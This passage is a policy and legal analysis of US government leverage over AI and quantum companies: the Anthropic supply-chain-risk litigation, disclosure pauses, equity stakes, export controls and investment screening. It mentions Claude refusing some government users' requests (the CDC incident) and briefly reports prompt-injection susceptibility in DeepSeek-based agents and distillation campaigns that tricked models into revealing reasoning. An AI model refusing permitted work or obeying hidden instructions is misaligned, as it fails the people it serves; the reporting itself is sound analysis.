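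A voluntary pause avoids most First Amendment problems, because the amendment limits what the government can impose and a company is free to keep quiet. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce a company into silence, but someone would have to sue and prove coercion. The companies have reasons not to sue. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and Anthropic lost two products for 18 days in June.

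### How quantum researchers publish

Quantum researchers have long had to decide what to reveal about breaking encryption, and they have usually published their estimates of the machine needed to run Shor's algorithm on real keys. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits running for under a week. Such papers help governments set deadlines for replacing encryption and are of little immediate use to an attacker, since nobody has a machine like this.

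Google was more guarded in March 2026. Its researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could, within minutes, break the elliptic-curve encryption used by Bitcoin, but they withheld the quantum circuit that would do it. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a claim is true without learning how to reproduce the result. Outsiders could use the proof to verify that the circuit existed and how large it was, but not to improve the circuit or check Google's assumptions about future hardware.

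### Who gains from silence?

Supporters of restriction worry that an attacker who learns a newly discovered method could read messages or forge signatures before the affected systems are replaced. The attack on HAWK does not support this argument, because nobody had deployed HAWK and publishing the attack endangered no one. But RSA and elliptic-curve encryption are used almost everywhere. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which understand the problem, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move all their own systems to post-quantum encryption.

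The opposing argument is that defenders need to know about flaws, and the HAWK case strongly supports it. If the flaw had stayed secret, HAWK might have become a standard, and companies would have built it into products that they later had to replace. Anthropic could have warned the designers privately, but other cryptographers needed the details to check similar schemes. Most of HAWK's designers work in Europe, so a rule limiting such findings to people with American clearances could have kept the flaw from the people who had to act on it.

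The NSA's proposed first look is also a problem because the agency benefits from weak encryption. In 2006 the United States adopted a standard random number generator that the NSA had promoted, and researchers soon warned that it could contain a back door. The standards agency dropped it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American critics have objected that this gives Chinese spies early access to the flaws.

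Critics also say that research will happen elsewhere. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. Governments and many universities could afford the HAWK attack, but it also needed a model that only Anthropic and its chosen partners had. That would have kept most rivals from repeating it in July, but not for long. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, and said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause.

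Secrecy can therefore give defenders some extra months, but these help only if defenders know what to replace. The government has urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption without naming the methods affected by the new findings. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the problem are sworn to secrecy. The clearest public advice came from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve encryption is affected. The NSA could confirm or correct this advice without revealing how the attacks work.

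## The government as customer and shareholder

The NSA mostly had to ask AI companies to keep quiet about code-breaking, but officials have a stronger position with a company that wants to sell to them. They can buy elsewhere, write conditions into contracts or, under two US laws, exclude a supplier as a security risk. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used both laws against Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. The US government has also begun to take shares in technology companies, so it can be the regulator, customer and part-owner of the same business.

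### Two laws for shutting out a supplier

The older law, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that attackers would plant flaws in military technology. The newer one, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains how section 3252 works. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explains how section 4713 works.

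| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | The Defense Secretary | The head of an agency |
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party might do** | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an IT product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **Main procedural safeguard** | Congress receives an explanation, including which milder measures officials considered | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
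| **Where to challenge it** | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws require officials to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Officials can then refuse to contract with the supplier and stop other contractors from using it as a subcontractor on the affected work.

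Neither law lets officials ban a supplier from all business with defence contractors. If a contractor builds Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into a mission-planning system for the Air Force and also uses it to draft advertisements, a designation can end its use in the planning system but not in the advertising. Coding tools are a harder case. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this, but not under that designation. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend reads the section 4713 designation as limited to Defense Department work on covered systems.

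### From contract dispute to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

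In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

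On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

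Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The California court dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court, gives 6 March.

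Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March the California court suspended the section 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its reason, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, was that judges should not manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in early June. About a week later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law.

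### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government violated the First Amendment by using the section 3252 designation to retaliate against Anthropic for its public criticism of the government.

Much of Lin's reasoning concerned how Claude works on military systems. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The government did not dispute evidence that, once the Pentagon has installed the model, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many IT suppliers could do the same if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its questions and public criticism.

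Michael's assessment supported her view of the motive. In it, he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat to use the Defense Production Act was also hard to reconcile with the designation, since officials use that act to secure products they consider essential. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

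Michael's friendly email is weaker evidence than it looks, because a buyer can distrust a supplier and still want a contract that removes the reason for distrust. But the government weakened this defence by telling the court that it feared secret tampering whatever its contractual rights. If that was its fear, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, and that Hegseth never explained which milder measures he considered. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

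The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and officials may still end Anthropic's contracts by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals court ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes his definitions, under which to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use can mean "to decline to grant or allow".

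The majority then found enough evidence of a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

The constitutional claims failed too. The majority decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also decided that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough.

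Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk if it can enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A mapping company that openly sold the Pentagon software with a technical block on targeting would have deceived nobody, but it could now be excluded from other defence work. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, fears that such uncertainty will discourage commercial suppliers.

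The majority's best point is that a commander whose software refuses an order has the same problem whether the supplier is a saboteur or a company with principles. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied at the May hearing that the government could simply decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would not by itself remove Claude from systems that other contractors supply, but the Pentagon could bar Claude in its contracts with them without calling Anthropic a security risk.

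### Why the two courts disagreed

Both courts could be right about the statutes. An American company that openly insists on a contract term is hard to describe as "an adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, but it still falls under "any person". The California case was also broader, because it included the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's attempted ban on private business.

The courts also weighed similar evidence differently. Government lawyers in California relied on an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

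The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Both courts examined Michael's assessment and the actions of the same officials in the same week, but Lin saw punishment for speech where the D.C. Circuit saw a failed negotiation. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. Lin accepted that the Pentagon deserved some deference but thought there was little in the record to defer to.

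On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. However, three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests. The section 4713 exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

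### Bans on foreign suppliers

When governments exclude a technology supplier, they usually do so because they fear a foreign state's influence over it. In 2017 the United States ordered its agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, partly because Russian law could require the company to help Russian intelligence services. Congress later barred agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies, and from contracting with businesses that use that equipment in important systems.

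Chinese AI services have received similar treatment. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government use in early 2025, as did several American agencies and states. The main fear was that the Chinese government could obtain whatever officials typed into the chatbot. That risk does not arise when an agency runs DeepSeek's open model on its own servers, but manipulation by outsiders is still a concern. In September 2025 CAISI reported that AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents using American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed.

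Anthropic was excluded for a different reason. According to the appeals court, the Pentagon objected to a contract term, which Anthropic could have changed. DeepSeek cannot remove its obligations under Chinese law by contract, so a ban on DeepSeek is easier to justify as the only remedy.

Foreign-owned companies keep some legal protections. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", though the court left the listing in place while officials reconsidered. Five weeks later the same court allowed the government to notify Anthropic only after acting, under a law that permits delay in urgent cases. Whether the Pentagon's need was urgent therefore matters, and Hegseth's decision to let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months suggests that it was not.

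### Buying post-quantum encryption

Governments also use their purchases to change what companies make. No general American law requires private companies to replace RSA encryption in their products, but federal agencies can refuse to buy products that still depend on it. Many suppliers will then upgrade their products for all customers, because maintaining two versions costs more.

The deadlines of 2030 and 2031 in President Trump's June order on post-quantum encryption are at least four years earlier than the previous government-wide goal of 2035, set in 2022. Military and intelligence systems already had a demanding timetable from the NSA:

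- From 1 January 2027, new purchases must support the NSA's chosen post-quantum algorithms, with some exceptions.
- By the end of 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support them.
- By the end of 2031, agencies must use them throughout these systems, again with some exceptions.

Suppliers have less time than these dates suggest. An agency may keep a router for a decade, so one that it buys in 2027 could still be in service when the deadlines arrive. Agencies must also use encryption modules that have passed federal validation, which often takes more than a year, so a supplier that finishes its software in mid-2029 could easily miss a 2030 deadline.

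A buying rule can also commit agencies to a mistake, such as using a signature scheme with a hidden flaw like HAWK's. Agencies can limit this risk by buying products whose encryption the supplier can change with a software update.

### Shares in quantum companies

In September 2026 the quantum computer makers D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave the Commerce Department shares in return for an award of up to $100 million. Unlike an ordinary research grant, the shares let taxpayers profit directly if the company grows.

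At the $10 billion valuation investors gave Quantinuum in September 2025, a $100 million award would buy only about 1% of the company. But the rights attached to shares can matter more than their number. In August 2025 the US government agreed to turn $8.9 billion of support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gained the right to buy another 5% of Intel at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. That term discourages Intel from selling control of the business to any buyer, foreign or American, and it does so without a CFIUS review. A similar term in a quantum company's agreement would give officials influence over who owns the company later, before any buyer appeared.

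The Commerce Department also writes the export rules for these companies' products. Quantinuum's Helios computer, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08% for operations on two qubits. It does not need an export licence under the 2024 quantum rule, because the rule covers a computer of that size only if its error rate is 0.01% or lower. At 100 qubits the limit rises to 0.1%, so a version with two more qubits and the same error rate would need a licence from the Commerce Department, which is also a Quantinuum shareholder.

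D-Wave is best known for quantum annealers, which the rule does not cover. If officials considered controlling annealers, they would be deciding whether to restrict the sales of a company in which the department owns shares.

### Can an owner and customer regulate fairly?

The department could favour these companies in other ways. As a voting member of CFIUS, it helps decide whether their competitors may accept foreign money. The June quantum order also has it promote the industry's foreign sales while helping to restrict exports. A competitor that loses a case has reason to doubt that officials judged it on its merits, even if they did. The stakes are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how they affect decisions.

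Supporters of public stakes can argue that private investors may not wait long enough for quantum computing. Useful machines could still be years away, and the United States does not want to depend on foreign suppliers for a computer that can break codes. This is a good argument for public funding, but it is weaker as an argument for public ownership. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, already pays quantum companies in stages, without taking shares, under a programme that tests whether their designs could work. Shares could earn taxpayers a profit, but they also create a conflict of interest.

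That conflict is manageable. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks, mostly through shares without ordinary voting rights, and eventually recovered more than it had put in. Other agencies did most of the day-to-day supervision. Separating ownership from regulation would work just as well for quantum companies, although they may be glad to keep the government as a shareholder for many years, while the banks wanted to buy it out as soon as they recovered. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends that governments keep the two roles apart. The United States could move the quantum shares to a body that has no part in export licensing or investment screening. The Treasury would be a poor choice because it chairs CFIUS.

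The roles of customer and security judge are harder to separate, because the Pentagon has to decide whether the products it uses are safe. It can at least give the two jobs to different people. Its regulations already assign the risk assessment for a section 3252 designation to the under secretary for intelligence. But in Anthropic's case, Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but Lin found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules.

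## What companies must do and what it costs them

Even a fairly small technology company may have to deal with several agencies within half a year. Corvane, an invented example, has 140 employees in San Francisco and London. It sells software for designing qubit chips and is about to train a general-purpose AI model that should be especially good at finding and fixing software flaws. It wants to release the model on 1 July 2027. Several of its engineers are Chinese or Iranian citizens. A Gulf state's investment fund has offered $60 million for 12% of the company and the right to send an observer to board meetings.

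### Technology first, then owners

Corvane should classify its products first, because the result affects its investor, staff and customers. The US control list covers software specially designed for developing controlled qubit chips, so Corvane needs a licence or an exception to send that code abroad, even to its own London office. The exception for countries with equal controls may cover Britain, but Corvane has to check that it applies to this kind of software.

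No entry on the list covers the weights of AI models as such, now that the Commerce Department has withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule. Other laws set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. Corvane expects to use about 2 × 10²⁵, which is a fifth of the threshold in the three American state laws but twice the EU's. If it plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run will pass the EU threshold.

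The classification also determines whether Corvane has to file with CFIUS. It would need a licence to export its chip-design software to the Gulf state, so filing is compulsory. The separate filing duty for government-owned investors applies only to stakes of at least 25%. Corvane should ask who else has money or influence in the fund and whether it has Chinese partners, because CFIUS will want to know. In Britain, the parties would have no duty to notify the government, as with the 8% stake in the earlier example, but ministers could still call in the deal for review.

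### The calendar

These dates assume that CFIUS responds about as quickly as it did in 2025 and that no government shutdown stops the clock.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Corvane approves the training run, classifies its products and lists its owners and the staff who need controlled files |
| 11 January | Corvane and the fund sign the investment agreement |
| 15 January | They send CFIUS a draft notice |
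| 18 January | Last day to notify the European Commission about the model |
| 2 February | CFIUS accepts the formal notice |
| 19 March | The first review ends, and CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| 3 May | Corvane gives the US government access to the finished model |
| 4 May | The investigation ends |
| 2 June | Trusted partners get the model |
| 1 July | Public release |
| 3 August | A second CFIUS investigation ends, if the parties refiled on 4 May |

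The last line should worry the finance director. If the fund and CFIUS need more time to agree on conditions, the money may arrive a month after the launch it was supposed to pay for. Corvane needs enough cash, or a loan from another lender, to get through the summer without the fund's money.

Because the benchmark is secret, Corvane should ask well before May whether the government considers its model covered by the testing framework. If officials say no, Corvane can offer the British AI Security Institute the same weeks for testing, or release earlier. If they say yes, Corvane can use the month between the partners' access and the public release to fix any weakness the partners find in its safeguards. It should give access first to partners who maintain widely used software, then to business customers whose identity it has checked, and finally to everyone.

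### Terms for the Gulf investment

The investment agreement should make CFIUS clearance a condition of completion. When filing is compulsory, the fund can't buy the shares at once and wait for clearance only before taking the observer seat. Under Treasury guidance from 2023, the first transfer of shares counts as completion even if the rights come later.

The parties also need a long-stop date, after which either can withdraw from the deal. A June date would pass during a second CFIUS round. The president would have 15 days after 3 August to decide, so 31 August is safer.

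A break fee compensates one side if the deal fails because of a risk the other agreed to bear. Intel paid Tower Semiconductor $353 million, about 6.5% of the purchase price, when China did not approve their merger in time. At a similar rate, the Gulf fund would owe Corvane about $4 million. The fund will reasonably resist paying if Corvane caused the refusal, for instance by hiding an export violation. The contract should therefore list the security conditions the fund must accept and require it to pay the fee if it rejects them. Agreeing on that list early also helps the parties answer a CFIUS proposal within the three-day deadline.

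Until clearance, the fund can see Corvane's accounts, customer contracts and legal risks, but Corvane should keep source code and chip designs out of the documents it shares, because disclosing them could violate export controls.

A mitigation agreement for a 12% stake would probably restrict the fund and its observer much as in the earlier example of the quantum start-up, and would also bar them from seeing weights and training data. A government-approved security officer would control the fund's visits and report breaches directly to the agencies. An outside auditor would check the records each year. A separate board of American citizens to run the sensitive business would be excessive for an investor with one observer, but officials might demand one if the fund were buying control. The foreign owner would then keep only a few decisions, such as whether to sell the business.

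Much of this cost is fixed. If the officer and the audits cost $400,000 a year, Corvane would spend 0.7% of the money it raised on them each year, while the quantum start-up, which was raising $4 million, would spend 10%.

### Nationality and hiring law

Export law requires Corvane to find out which engineers are foreign persons, but hiring law can penalise it for asking in the wrong way. The export rules treat citizens, US nationals, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as "U.S. persons" who need no licence, so an engineer's passport does not reliably show what technology she may see.

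| Engineer | U.S. person? | Access to controlled chip-design code |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card, San Francisco | Yes | No licence needed |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, San Francisco | No | Allowed under the general licence for quantum staff, with yearly reports |
| Iranian citizen with asylum, San Francisco | Yes | No licence needed |
| Iranian citizen on a British work visa, London | No | None until Corvane has confirmed permission under both the export rules and US sanctions on Iran |

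In 2023 the Justice Department announced that General Motors would pay $365,000 to settle a discrimination case over its export compliance checks. Until at least September 2021, the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them, although they did not need a licence to see controlled technology. It had also combined its export check with its check on permission to work, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. The settlement required General Motors to separate the two checks, retrain staff and accept monitoring.

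Other employers made mistakes in their job advertisements. American CyberSystems advertised a post involving controlled material to citizens and permanent residents only, and the Justice Department found that this discriminated against refugees and people with asylum. Honda Aircraft also restricted jobs because it misunderstood the export rules. Such mistakes continue, and the Justice Department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* records that in March a manufacturing and distribution company agreed to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a U.S. person.

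Since 2025 the department has also pursued employers that prefer foreign workers. In one case, an AI tool had drafted a job advertisement that limited applications to people on certain visas. Corvane could therefore break the law by favouring its foreign engineers as well as by excluding them.

A safer procedure is to ask everyone who accepts a job involving controlled code the same yes-or-no question, whether they belong to any of the five groups. Only those who answer no need to give their nationality. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Issues Guidance on Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination* (2023) advises keeping this check separate from the form that proves permission to work. People on temporary visas have less protection against discrimination based on immigration status, but rejecting someone for being Iranian could still be unlawful. British equality law also covers nationality, so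 Corvane can't solve the problem by banning Iranians from its London office.

### Protecting the weights

Corvane's model has 200 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 400 gigabytes, and their size makes them easier to guard because they take longer to copy. The model sends out a million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, a total of 4 gigabytes. If Corvane limits outgoing traffic from the model's servers to 8 gigabytes a day, that leaves at most 4 gigabytes a day for a thief, who would need 100 days to copy the weights. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to 25 days, which is still long enough for Corvane to notice.

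Such a limit does not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Corvane should require two people to approve any copying of the weights and keep a log that neither can alter. It should apply these rules to every employee, because watching only its Chinese engineers would risk a discrimination claim and miss theft by anyone else.

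### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without obtaining the weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' advisory in detail. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They bought cheap access from resellers, spread their requests over pools of accounts, and tricked models into writing out their reasoning step by step. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so Corvane will need its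 defences in place on the day it releases a model.

The advisory gives better evidence of the companies' methods than of how much they gained or who directed them. It describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness" but presents no direct evidence of state direction. It also links the copying to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, but several of the American models it lists, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the first versions of both and could have helped only with later versions.

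The agencies recommend limiting use and paying closer attention to accounts that reach their limits immediately or use far more than expected for their subscriptions. Limits on single accounts achieve little alone, because if Corvane allowed each account a million tokens a day, someone with 1,000 accounts could still collect a billion. Corvane therefore has to look for accounts that behave alike, pay in similar ways or are used in turn.

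Identity checks make this harder for copiers but don't stop them. Lawfare describes intermediaries who produce fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks.

The most contentious recommendation is to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. Secrecy helps because a copier who knows about the change can open another account. But Corvane's best customers, security firms that scan millions of lines of code, may look a lot like copiers. If Corvane secretly weakens the model for one of them by mistake, the firm may tell a hospital that unsafe software is safe. Corvane should slow down or suspend such customers openly, and secretly weaken the model only for accounts whose owners it can't identify.

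The agencies also want AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts, because each company sees only part of a network. They did not say who would organise this, or what would protect competitors that exchange customer data.

### If the model goes offline

The Fable 5 shutdown gave Anthropic's customers only hours to find a replacement. Corvane should keep its previous model running after the launch, since the June order did not apply to Anthropic's older models. It should also test its customers' most important tasks on that model, so that customers know beforehand what they would lose by switching to it. A bank that scans its code every night might accept a weaker scan for two weeks, but a company whose only product runs on Corvane's model needs a second supplier.

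Better customer records could reduce the number of users who lose access in a shutdown. If Corvane's business customers have already certified which of their users are U.S. persons, Corvane might be able to keep serving those users under a similar order, which Anthropic could not do. The contracts should state that Corvane can suspend access to comply with a government order, and whether customers get refunds.

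Shareholders need to know about these risks. Corvane is private, so it would disclose them in the investment agreement, including its duty to file with CFIUS and the possibility of an export order. A listed company has stricter duties. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, it must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material to investors, unless the Attorney General allows a delay for national security or public safety. A theft of model weights could easily be material. The company can't publish classified test results, but it shouldn't promise a July launch when it knows that officials have objected.

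### What investment screening costs

Corvane's legal bills would be easy to add up. It is much harder to count the investors who never made an offer.

*Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang, 2024) found that screening cut the number of cross-border mergers and share purchases in a newly screened sector by 11.7% to 16%. The study covered 43 countries from 2007 to 2022. For a country that starts screening quantum companies, for example, the method compares the change in quantum deals there with the change in deals in the country's other sectors and in quantum deals in countries that don't screen them. This removes the effect of a national recession or a worldwide boom in quantum investment.

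The fall was in purchases of minority stakes, while majority purchases increased. It faded after two years, but investors did not later make up the missed deals. The method can't rule out that some event both led a government to screen a sector and changed investment there, although there was no sign of different trends beforehand. The method also can't show how many of the missing deals were dangerous ones the government wanted to stop.

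Start-up funding fell more. Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna (*Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, 2025) used a similar method on European start-ups and found about 21% fewer cross-border venture deals after screening began. Late-stage deals, which fund a company's expansion, fell by about 37%, while early-stage deals did not fall significantly. By their estimate, Europe lost about 2,000 deals in screened sectors between 2007 and 2022, compared with about 7,200 that went ahead. That total is rougher than the percentages because it applies an effect estimated from pre-pandemic deals to later years as well, when screening spread fastest.

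They attribute much of the loss to uncertainty and legal costs, since EU governments prohibited only about 1% of the deals they screened in 2022. That low rate is weak evidence, because a law that deterred every hostile buyer would also lead to few prohibitions. Their figures by investor are better evidence. Deals involving investors from outside the OECD fell by about 59%, which is roughly what the governments wanted. But late-stage deals by investors from OECD countries, most of them allies, also fell by about 36%, and security fears are unlikely to explain much of that.

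American evidence shows that the harm can spread to domestic investors. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes a study by Paine comparing the industries most affected by the 2018 investment law with others. Chinese venture funds backed about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries, and the total number of start-ups that got funding fell by 10%. Chinese funds had taken part in only about a tenth of the funding rounds, so their withdrawal alone can't explain a fall that large. American funds that used to invest alongside them cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. The trade dispute with China was worsening in the same years and may have hit the affected industries harder than others.

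*Shielding or Stifling* (2025) found that after news of the first deal CFIUS blocked in a sector, entrepreneurial firms there produced about 18% fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years. The cases date from 2008 to 2017, before the reform, when CFIUS blocked very few deals. A firm that no longer expects a foreign buyer may also patent less without inventing less.

*Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, is more favourable to the American law. It finds that Chinese purchases fell sharply after 2018 while those by allied countries' firms held steady or rose. Allied buyers of whole companies may therefore have coped well, even if start-ups lost smaller investments. The fall in Chinese purchases is harder to attribute to the law, because Beijing had started restricting its companies' foreign spending in late 2016.

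The benefits are even harder to measure. Paine and her co-authors cite research showing that after a foreign company invests in an American start-up, patenting in the same technology rises in the investor's home country. Investments by Chinese companies had two to three times the average effect. This supports the fear that knowledge leaks abroad, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge had military value. Nobody has measured the harm to security from these leaks. In one economic model they describe, raising barriers to foreign corporate investors could make sense if that harm were worth 2.3% of national income, and lowering them made sense if it were smaller.

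### What export controls cost suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to US export control lists. It covered 250 announcements affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. From ten days before an announcement to 20 days after, the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion.

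These are losses in market value, and a supplier can lose market value without losing the same amount in sales. But company accounts show that the affected suppliers also lost revenue and cut jobs relative to similar exporters to China, although they did not significantly reduce capital spending. The R Street Institute, which campaigns against broader controls, puts the falls at 8.6% for revenue and 6.6% for employment.

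The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods. After three years, the suppliers had not found enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they lost. Meanwhile, the listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and foreign companies that already supplied them earned more. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found a similar shift in trade data. American chip exports fell, while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment.

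The share-price results cover listed companies, most of them large, so they are of little use to Corvane in estimating its own likely losses. They also predate the most recent controls on AI chips and quantum technology. More companies now face the same problem. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

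### Who carries the most

The largest AI developers have the most duties. They must comply with both state and EU laws, and officials may decide who gets their models first. But they can employ full-time specialists for each of these tasks. Their main risk is a sudden order, which can cost them more in a week than paperwork does in a year.

A start-up like Corvane has fewer duties, but mistakes do it more harm. It depends on late-stage investors, the group that pulled back most in Europe, and a three-month delay could use up its cash. It might turn down a good foreign offer because a worse domestic one would close sooner.

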